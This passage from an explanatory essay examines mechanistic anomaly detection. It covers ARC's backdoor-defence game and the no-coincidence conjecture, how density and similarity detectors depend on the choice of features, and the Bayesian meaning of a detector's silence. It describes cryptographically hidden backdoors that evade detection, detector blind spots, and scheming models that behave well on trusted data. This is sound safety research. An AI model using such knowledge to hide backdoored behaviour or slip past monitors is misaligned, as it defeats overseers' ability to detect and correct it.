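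The Fermat test gives no obvious way to derive the better test, and Christiano points out that people were in this position until the 1970s. To get from the Fermat test to a reliable one, an automatic method would have had to find something fundamental about primality without using any facts about numbers, which he calls "a tall order".

Training could run into the same problem. It might produce a network that makes Fermat-like predictions, while a network that distinguishes the two mechanisms is more complex and harder to learn. Christiano would be more optimistic if someone could describe a reliable test as a small change to the Fermat test, for example by listing which parts to randomise. He thinks this may be possible for a randomised version of the AKS test, which replaces *a* with an expression containing an unknown *X* and checks whether

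(*a* + *X*)ⁿ ≡ *a* + *X*ⁿ (mod *n*)

Even then, training might find one test much more easily than the other.

### Christiano's estimate

ARC's plan in 2022 relied on the conjecture that an efficient test can distinguish any two sufficiently different mechanisms. Christiano estimated a 20% chance that some formal version of this is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. He knew of no function with two clearly different mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. But he considered this weak evidence for the conjecture, because a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics, and it is hard to look for counterexamples without a precise definition of "different mechanisms". ARC still has no such definition, so the conjecture remains neither proved nor refuted.

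If it is false, the consequences extend beyond anomaly detection. When no efficient test for tampering exists, neither interpretability research nor training a model to answer questions honestly can supply one. Christiano suggests relying on other properties of tampering in that case. Developers could add so many independent sensors that fooling them is harder than protecting the diamond. Or they could make the sensors too robust to be fooled by accident, and hope that a system that deliberately plans to fool them must contain some detectable sign of the plan. He is uneasy about depending on sensors alone, because the defender's physical advantage might then be the only thing holding back the most capable AI systems.

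### A game between an attacker and a defender

ARC has made more progress on a related problem that it can state exactly. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game about functions that take a string of bits and output 0 or 1. Both the original and the backdoored function must belong to an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

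1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that disagrees with *f* on *x*\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

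The defender can inspect the function and run it on other inputs, but doesn't get the other version for comparison. Nobody tells the defender what kind of trigger to expect.

The trigger must be drawn at random after the attacker chooses *f*. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an *f* whose single 1 is at the trigger, then move that 1 to a random input to make *f*\*. Whether the defender received *f* or *f*\*, the input that came with it would be unrelated to the location of the 1, so the defender could only guess.

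With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension *d* is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε) )

where Θ(*d*ε) is a quantity proportional to *d*ε, apart from bounded factors. The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

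To win, the defender relearns the function from a limited number of random samples, then compares the new version's answer on the suspicious input with the function's actual answer. A small enough sample probably contains no input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree, so the new version should agree with *f*. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If *d* is 100 and ε is one in a million, the defender can train each new version on about 200,000 samples and win at least 99.8% of the time. But if the attacker uses only 100 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible, changing one answer produces a function that looks just as normal as the original.

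This guarantee is less useful for large models. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, so for a network with billions of parameters, the guarantee would cover only extremely rare faults. The method also takes exponential time.

Efficient defence is possible whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from samples, because the defender can use that algorithm to make the new versions. Efficient here means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length and of 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable chance of losing, and that ε is small enough. But Christiano and colleagues also constructed classes, though artificial ones, that are efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable.

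### Looking at how a decision tree reaches its answer

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right depending on its value, until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the leaf's depth.

Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and never check the same bit twice on one path. The original and backdoored trees may disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth *k* in the original tree and *k*\* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction

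2^−(*k* + *k*\*)

of all inputs. So *k* + *k*\* must be at least 40. A random input has less than a 0.01% chance of reaching a depth of 20 or more in the original tree, because each leaf that deep receives at most one input in a million and there are at most 100 of them. The trigger is a random input, so *k* is almost certainly below 20, which puts *k*\* above 20. A defender who flags every input that reaches a depth of 20 or more will almost always win.

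This is mechanistic anomaly detection in a setting simple enough for a proof. An unusual answer in a small tree needs an unusually long path, so the defender can detect it from the path's length, without running the tree on any other input or knowing the right answer.

Other functions don't give themselves away so easily. Christiano and colleagues include an example by Thomas Read that uses formulas built from "and" and "or" gates. The original formula outputs 1 if *x*₃ and *x*₄ are both 1. The backdoored formula is

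[ (*x*₁ or *x*₂*x*₄) *x*₂ or *x*₃*x*₄ ] *x*₃

where *x*₂*x*₄ means "*x*₂ and *x*₄". It simplifies to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ or *x*₃*x*₄, so it gives a different answer only when the first three bits are 1 and the fourth is 0. A version with 31 bits differs from the original on just one input in about two billion. Yet each gate receives every possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that checks each gate separately finds nothing rare about the trigger. In the simplified formula, the part *x*₁*x*₂…*x*₃₀ is 1 on only one input in a billion, which makes the trigger obvious. A defence for formulas might therefore have to rewrite them first.

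Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits, because an attacker can use cryptography to plant faults that no efficient test can find. Christiano and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

Each of these circuits has a simple test, since anyone who knew the trigger could compare new inputs with it. But the theorem implies that no efficient method can find a working test from the circuit alone. The same difficulty arose with the Fermat test, because a reliable way to separate primes from Carmichael numbers existed long before anyone found it.

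### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to state precisely its belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for instance, mathematicians would expect there to be an explanation, even if they couldn't prove it. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

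Take a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. The coincidence, which ARC calls *P*, is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. If *n* is 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. A circuit that shuffled its inputs at random would give each of them about a one in a million chance of an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should do so. The probability that none does is roughly

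(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 20, this is a decimal point followed by about 455,000 zeros. Some circuits nevertheless have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice about it, and accepts or rejects them. The program must accept every circuit with property *P* when given some suitable advice, and for 99% of random circuits it must reject no matter what advice it is given. The advice serves as an explanation but doesn't have to be a proof, and the program may accept some circuits that lack the property.

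If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement in complexity theory that most experts, including ARC's researchers, think is false. With the 99% requirement, the program only has to detect structure that might produce the coincidence, which is much easier than deciding whether the coincidence happens.

For ARC, a trained network's low loss is a coincidence of this kind, because a random network would almost never perform so well. If even outrageous coincidences can lack short explanations, there may be nothing to compare a new output with. Even if the conjecture is true, that would not be enough to make anomaly detection work. Advice could exist without anyone being able to find it, and an explanation of a network's average performance need not distinguish one mechanism from another on a single input. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano is hopeful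 that explanations can be found because, in the history of mathematics, people have reliably explained by hand the thousands of surprising phenomena they discovered by hand. Training now discovers far more complex phenomena, and he hopes that a similar automatic search could explain them.

Critics in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* object that many mathematical statements are true but have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC's researchers reply that the principle allows for luck. There are about 1,000 possible 10-bit descriptions, so if each has a 1% chance of describing something true, about 10 will be true by chance and need no explanation. But not even one circuit of the type ARC suggests should have property *P* by luck. With *n* = 20, the number of possible circuits has about 70,000 digits, while the odds against a random one having the property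 are a number with about 455,000 digits.

The evidence so far is limited. ARC's researchers proved a similar principle for counting triangles in networks of points and lines, but found the result uninteresting because the setting was too simple. They also sampled small reversible circuits with property *P* and found that each had an obvious structure that explained why it had the property. They acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

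Later work has extended the conjecture without settling it. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that the conjecture, combined with one plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions of itself. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks and takes no position on whether it is true. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) June 2026 overview of its research, Winer still treats the general principle as an assumption. He also says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to turn a network's structure into useful advice.

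### Networks trained in the ordinary way

Nobody expects ordinary training to produce the cryptographic circuits. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obscure in a looser sense, since researchers already find trained networks very hard to reverse engineer. But developers know more than the defender in the game, because they can keep the training data and a record of the whole training process. Even the cryptographic backdoor would be easy to detect for someone who knew the secret information used to build it.

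The game also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, which favours the defender. This may not hold for a scheming model, whose trigger depends on what it has learned about the difference between training and release. Christiano and colleagues therefore distrust defences that learn a new version of the function, because the same kind of learning produced the scheming model. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how the model reaches its answer, like the one for decision trees, but they have few examples.

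The primality example may be more relevant to ordinary training than the cryptographic one, because it needs no attacker. Nobody designed the composite number 561 to pass the Fermat test. A network could learn a similar shortcut because it works on the training data, and a later search for good-looking outcomes could then find the cases where the shortcut fails.

Christiano suggests, however, that examples like the Fermat test may be possible only because primality has little internal structure. A diamond has a position, a weight and a history, and a model that predicts many different things about the vault has to keep track of them. If it predicts what the scales will show, what a guard will find and what happens when someone opens the door, it probably represents the diamond in some form that changes when a thief takes it. Detectors have also caught many planted backdoors, so the cases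 researchers have tested are easier than the worst case.

Developers would still need to check that a particular model has this kind of understanding. Christiano proposes monitoring how hard it is to get a model to answer questions honestly about what is happening in the world, so that developers would notice if it became harder.

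## Whether the catch-all hypothesis has only moved into the features and the baseline

Nobody can calculate how probable the evidence is under the catch-all hypothesis, that every explanation so far listed is false. An anomaly detector can raise an alarm without that number. A sceptic can object that the detector has only moved the problem:

1. A detector responds to a change of mechanism only if the change alters its features relative to its baseline.
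2. Some changes do not, and nobody can list them all.
3. So when a detector raises no alarm, these unlisted changes remain possible, just as unconceived rivals remain possible after someone has refuted every rival on a list.

The first premise follows from how detectors work, apart from alarms that go off by chance. The second is harder to judge. A developer can describe the blind spots of some detectors exactly. For example, a Mahalanobis detector with a threshold of 3 misses every input whose activations are at a Mahalanobis distance of less than 3 from the baseline mean. But the developer can't tell from this description which mechanisms put activations in that region of activation space.

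The baseline has the same weakness. Someone has to check it for faults before trusting it, and people can only check for faults they have thought of. The worst case is a scheming model that behaves well throughout the trusted data.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the detector has *only* moved the problem. Suppose there are 100 possible unnamed changes, and 90 of them would set off the alarm. If there is no alarm, ten remain, so the problem has moved but is also a tenth of its former size. If the detector would have caught none of the 100, nothing has been gained. In practice, nobody knows what fraction of the unnamed changes a detector would catch.

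### The same data in different coordinates

Developers can't avoid choosing features by measuring everything and flagging whatever is improbable. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this method does not reliably detect anomalies even when the distribution of normal data is known perfectly, because probability density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

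Suppose a guard walks one kilometre around the vault's building every night. Each round takes between 10 and 20 minutes, and the logarithms of the times are uniformly distributed. The owner can record each round as a time, a speed or the logarithm of the time. Any of these can be converted into the others, so they contain the same information.

| What the owner records | Density at the fastest round (10 minutes) | Density at the slowest round (20 minutes) | Least typical rounds |
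|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 0.144 | 0.072 | The slowest |
| Speed in km/h | 0.240 | 0.481 | The fastest |
| Logarithm of the time (base 2) | 1 | 1 | None |

A detector that flags the 5% of rounds with the lowest density will flag those over 19.3 minutes if the owner records times, and those under 10.4 minutes if the owner records speeds. If the owner records logarithms, every round has the same density, so the detector has no basis for flagging one over another.

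The general rule for an invertible change of coordinates *z* = *f*(*x*) is

*p*_Z(*z*) = *p*_X(*x*) / |*f*′(*x*)|

The density falls where *f* spreads points apart and rises where *f* pushes them together, so a suitable *f* can produce almost any density. If *s*(*x*) is a positive score chosen for every point, and the slope of *f* at *x* is *p*_X(*x*)/*s*(*x*), then the new density at each point is exactly *s*(*x*). The choice of *f* can therefore make any round look like the most typical one.

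Le Lan and Dinh prove this for any number of dimensions. They also show that in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution the same. Converting the data to a standard normal distribution, as Glow does, therefore doesn't prevent such a swap.

This can happen even in ordinary coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh constructed an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones that people would notice at once. The white pixels are so similar to one another that their density in ordinary colour values equals that of the black ones. A perfect density model therefore classifies both as normal and flags only one dark shade of grey.

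These results concern detectors that use density, but other detectors also depend on coordinates. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, because the covariance matrix changes to match. Taking logarithms of the activations would alter it. Keenan and colleagues' detector depends on the coordinates of the parameters. In many networks, multiplying the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the detector samples parameter settings close to the trained ones, so after this rescaling it would sample a different set of models.

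Le Lan and Dinh discuss one way to remove the dependence on coordinates: dividing the density of normal data by the density of a background distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the background distribution is an explicit guess about what anomalies look like, so the developer can remove the dependence only by stating an alternative hypothesis.

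### Similarity and instruments

A detector that measures similarity instead of density also needs someone to decide which properties matter. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 with what is now called the ugly duckling theorem. Suppose A and B are ordinary nights at the vault, C is the night of the theft, and every possible group of these nights counts as a property. "The diamond was in the vault" picks out A and B, while "it rained" might pick out A and C. There are eight groups, including the empty one, and each pair of nights is together in two of them. A and B, for example, are both in {A, B} and {A, B, C}.

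With *n* nights, any two have 2^(*n* − 2) properties in common. By this count, the theft is as similar to an ordinary night as two ordinary nights are to each other. (In the same way, a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.)

The theorem shows that some properties must carry more weight than others before anything can be unlike the baseline. Classification is still possible because in practice nobody gives every arbitrary group equal weight. For example, the vault's owner cares about the diamond and not about rain, and no amount of data from ordinary nights could supply that preference.

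The owner also has to be able to measure the properties that matter. Rowbottom extends the problem of unconceived alternatives from theories to instruments and experiments. Henry Cavendish used a torsion balance to measure the density of the Earth in 1798, long after Newton's death. The first recorded blind trial took place in the late eighteenth century, when commissioners appointed by Louis XVI of France investigated a supposed force called animal magnetism, although blind trials had been possible for centuries. What scientists could conclude about their theories depended on which tests they had thought of. On one reading of Karl Popper's account of testing, merely designing a harder test that could be carried out makes the old verdict on a theory out of date.

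Anomaly detection already has an example, the backdoor triggered by biographies of software engineers. A developer with only activation-based detectors would have found little sign of it and could not have known to measure correlations between losses.

### Neurons or dictionary items

Researchers still disagree about which coordinates to use for language models. Many turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he recommends studying a network's own neurons instead of a dictionary learned by a second model. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may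 be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and car fronts share.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. He says the figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored, and on what counts as one job.

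Other work from 2026 supports parts of this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as dictionary items. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a larger Qwen model to zero raised its loss by only 2.9%. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, reported that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

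Critics think the optimism is premature. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of removing weak activations on 23 models. For each token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

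A network has a fixed number of neurons, so a developer can monitor every one for anomalies, whereas a learned dictionary may have no item for an important concept. But a complete list of neurons can still leave out mechanisms that depend on combinations of neurons. Suppose two neurons are always either both active or both inactive on trusted inputs, but only the first is active on a new input. A detector that looks for neurons never active before would find nothing, because the first neuron has often been active. If a dictionary had an item for "the first without the second", that item would become active for the first time. Conversely, if a neuron that was never active on trusted inputs becomes active, the detector would find it, but the dictionary may have no item for it.

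Ignoring weak activations could also hide some mechanisms. Doing so raises average loss by 2.9%, which shows that these activations matter little on ordinary text, but a mechanism that operates on one input in a million would hardly affect the average. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes.

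Even once the units are chosen, people still have to describe them. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, so someone who read only that description would miss what the two cases have in common.

A readable description doesn't prove that the units are right either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a study in which standard brain-imaging methods found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, which someone still has to think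 of.

### What one set of features can cover

A set of features can detect many causes that nobody named, which is the best reply to the sceptic. Keenan and colleagues used the same basic method on seven kinds of image backdoor, several backdoors in language models, and adversarial examples. The method's basic score does not refer to any of them. If developers collect examples of an anomaly, they can also penalise correlation with those examples, but the detector doesn't need them.

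Naming the wrong alternative can make detection worse. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe on labelled examples of common misconceptions, expecting these to resemble the faulty rules that their quirky models used for Bob. The probe's average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance, which uses no examples of mistakes.

Neurons may offer similar breadth. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The models had acquired backdoors, broad misbehaviour, or traits passed on through seemingly unrelated training data. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In other tests, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so not naming the target made detection worse.

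This reply refutes the claim that a detector only moves the problem, but it doesn't show how much of the problem is left. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks, and they warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

### Combining detectors with different blind spots

A developer can also use several detectors, hoping that each catches what the others miss. Suppose two detectors each miss half of all unnamed changes and give false alarms on 5% of normal inputs, and the developer investigates whenever either one raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, together they miss a quarter of the changes and give false alarms on 9.75% of normal inputs. If they miss the same half, the second detector only adds false alarms.

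Existing activation-based detectors are close to the second case, since their successes and failures across tasks are almost perfectly correlated. On Llama's population questions, where flawed data made detection harder, the best detector that Johnston and colleagues tried had an AUROC of only 0.581. On review sentiment, the best AUROC was 0.741. Using labelled anomalies to choose the best detector for each task would not have solved either problem.

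Detectors based on other quantities are more promising, which is why Keenan and colleagues present theirs as a complement to activation-based methods. The software-engineer backdoor shows that their detector can catch something those methods miss. But Johnston and colleagues got no improvement from simple combinations of activation and attribution features, even though the two kinds fail on somewhat different tasks.

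Adding detectors can't remove every blind spot, because Janssen's theorem also applies to a combination of tests. A developer also can't confirm that two detectors miss different unnamed changes, because the overlap in what they miss can only be measured on anomalies that somebody has already thought of.

### Ruling out one error at a time

Deborah Mayo's philosophy of science suggests a more modest aim. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) requires, at minimum, that evidence for a conjecture come from a test that would probably have refuted it if it were false. A test can be severe for a narrow claim without being severe for a whole theory. Weighing the vault's pedestal is a severe test of whether the thief left it empty, but it provides little evidence about whether the thief left a glass copy.

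Mayo (2021), in *Can Scientific Theories Be Warranted with Severity?*, also answers the objection that some unknown rival might always explain a success. This objection applies to any hypothesis, even a true and well-tested one. Anyone who always accepted it would never recognise a true hypothesis, so it is an unreliable way to find errors. Mayo calls a rival "rigged" if its only content is that it agrees with whatever evidence turns up.

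Researchers have measured specific failures, such as the near-chance performance of Mahalanobis distance on the software-engineer backdoor, so the sceptic's argument is not rigged in this way. It would be if it only asserted that an undetectable change might have occurred.

Mayo's main example is the testing of general relativity. Physicists built a framework of adjustable parameters that covers many theories of gravity. They used it to test claims about quantities such as how much the Sun bends light, without assuming that any one theory was true. Even a theory that nobody has written down implies some value for the bending. The parameter works like a detector's feature, because measuring it can rule out many theories at once without naming them.

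*Coping With Severe Test Anxiety* (Roberts, 2013) raises two difficulties. The first is that, by Mayo's definition, none of the tests Newton's theory of gravity passed was severe. General relativity predicted the same results to within the precision of the time, so Newton's theory would have passed even if it was false. This is true even though nobody had yet thought of general relativity. Scientists can therefore be wrong about whether a test was severe for the same reason they can be wrong about whether a list of hypotheses is complete, which is that there may be an alternative they haven't thought of.

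The second difficulty affects narrow claims too. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at another time. They needed few assumptions to conclude that the stars' apparent positions had shifted by about 1.75 seconds of arc. To conclude that the Sun's gravity had caused the shift, they also had to assume, for instance, that no dust cloud had acted as a lens that day. More detailed conclusions about causes require researchers to rule out more alternatives.

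Mayo's approach still works well for specific faults. If a detector catches 90% of a certain kind of backdoor on inputs that trigger it, the absence of an alarm on such an input is good evidence that this kind of backdoor did not produce the output, but it is not good evidence that the usual mechanism did. Mayo (2024) similarly argues in *Error statistics, Bayes-factor Tests and the Fallacy of Non-exhaustive Alternatives* that data can strongly favour a hypothesis over one chosen competitor even though the hypothesis is poorly supported.

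Treating an alarm as evidence of a change doesn't require a catch-all hypothesis, but treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of no change does. *Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* considers a woman who makes 100 judgements and gets 60 right. The chance of doing at least this well by guessing is about 3%, so the result is a severe test of the claim that she can do better than guess. Testing the opposite claim, that she is guessing, requires the probability of the result if she is *not* guessing. That probability depends on how skilled she is, which nobody has specified, so this test needs a catch-all hypothesis.

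An anomaly detector is in the same position. Its baseline shows how often it raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a problem.

### An alarm and the absence of one

Suppose that before running a detector, the vault's owner gives a probability of 0.90 to the usual cause of a prediction, 0.07 to the named rivals together, and 0.03 to the catch-all. The detector stays silent, meaning that it raises no alarm, with probability 0.95 if the usual cause is at work and 0.10 if a named rival is. Let *q* be the probability of silence if the catch-all is true. Then

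P(catch-all | silence) = 0.03*q* / (0.855 + 0.007 + 0.03*q*)

P(changed cause | alarm) = [0.063 + 0.03(1 − *q*)] / [0.045 + 0.063 + 0.03(1 − *q*)]

The owner doesn't know *q*, but results on the software-engineer backdoor suggest how much it could vary. Keenan and colleagues' detector has an AUROC of 0.98 on this backdoor, and Mahalanobis distance has 0.554. If the scores for normal and triggered inputs follow normal distributions of equal width and the false alarm rate is 5%, the first method misses about 10% of triggered inputs and the second misses about 93%. The table therefore compares *q* = 0.10 with *q* = 0.95, at which an unnamed cause is no more likely to raise an alarm than the usual one.

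| Probability after the detector has run | *q* = 0.10 | *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| **Silence:** usual cause | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| **Silence:** named rival | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| **Silence:** catch-all | 0.35% | 3.2% |
| **Alarm:** usual cause | 33.3% | 41.1% |
| **Alarm:** named rival | 46.7% | 57.5% |
| **Alarm:** catch-all | 20.0% | 1.4% |

After an alarm, the probability that the cause has changed is 67% or 59%, depending on *q*, and it can't fall below 58% for any value of *q*. The owner should investigate in either case and doesn't need to settle the value of *q* first. The probability that the cause is one nobody has named is much less certain, at 20% or 1.4%, but an investigation can help with that too.

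After silence, the catch-all is nine times as probable if *q* is 0.95 as it is if *q* is 0.10. At 0.10, silence cuts its probability from 3% to 0.35%. At 0.95, silence raises it slightly, because the named rivals become less likely and part of the probability they lose goes to the catch-all. An owner who can't put any limit on *q* can say only that the catch-all's probability is at most 3.4%. That limit comes almost entirely from the 3% the owner started with, so silence guarantees no reduction.

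The catch-all's starting probability is also a guess. If the owner had given the catch-all 0.33 and the usual cause 0.60, the catch-all's probability after silence would be about 5% with *q* = 0.10 and 35% with *q* = 0.95.

Interpreting an alarm also requires assumptions, though they are easier to check. An alarm is strong evidence here because the detector catches 90% of the named rivals, a rate the owner can test. Suppose instead that there were no named rivals and the catch-all had a probability of 0.10. With *q* = 0.95, an alarm would leave that probability unchanged, because alarms would be equally common whether or not the cause had changed. However rare false alarms are, an alarm is evidence of a change only if alarms are more common when the cause has changed than when it hasn't.

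The owner can't learn *q* by waiting for more silence, either. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) study a similar problem in science in *The No Alternatives Argument*. If scientists search hard for an alternative to a theory and find none, their failure can be evidence that few alternatives exist, and so evidence for the theory. But it is also evidence that the problem is too hard for them. Dawid and colleagues show that the failure may support the second conclusion more than the first, depending on what the scientists believed beforehand.

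Silence from a detector has the same two explanations. Suppose the owner thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.95. The overall probability of silence is 0.865 if *q* is 0.10 and 0.891 if it is 0.95. After one silent result, the probability that the detector is the bad one, with *q* = 0.95, rises only from 50% to 50.7%. The usual cause is probably at work, so the owner expects silence from either detector, and observing it barely helps to tell them apart.

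### Why planted faults do not fix *q*

The share of planted faults that the detector misses is evidence about the 0.10 in the calculation, because a fault is a named rival once researchers have planted it. They can use that share to estimate *q* only if unnamed causes are about as easy to detect as planted ones.

Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on this. They use backdoors because researchers can't reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively without being made to, and they hope the methods will carry over to faults that arise naturally. There are reasons to doubt that they will. Narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces, and researchers choose faults they know how to plant and score. They also tend to develop detectors on these planted faults, so the detectors may work better on them than on others.

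Even among planted faults, there is no single miss rate to carry over. Strictly, *q* is an average over every cause in the catch-all:

*q* = Σ *w*ᵢ *q*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the probability of silence if cause *i* is at work, and *w*ᵢ is that cause's share of the catch-all's probability. Suppose half the weight is on causes that the detector misses 10% of the time and half on causes that it misses 95% of the time. Then *q* is about 0.53. If 90% of the weight is on the first group, it is about 0.19, and if 90% is on the second, about 0.87. Testing more faults gives better estimates of some of the *q*ᵢ, but the weights depend on how likely each unnamed cause is. This is the difficulty that led Salmon to call the catch-all's likelihood intractable.

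Researchers can get closer to *q* by hiding some kinds of fault from the people or programs that build the detector. Feng and colleagues, for example, left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of their guard model's training data. Testing on these kinds is fairer than testing on faults the detector was built for, but Feng and colleagues still had to know about all seven to leave them out.
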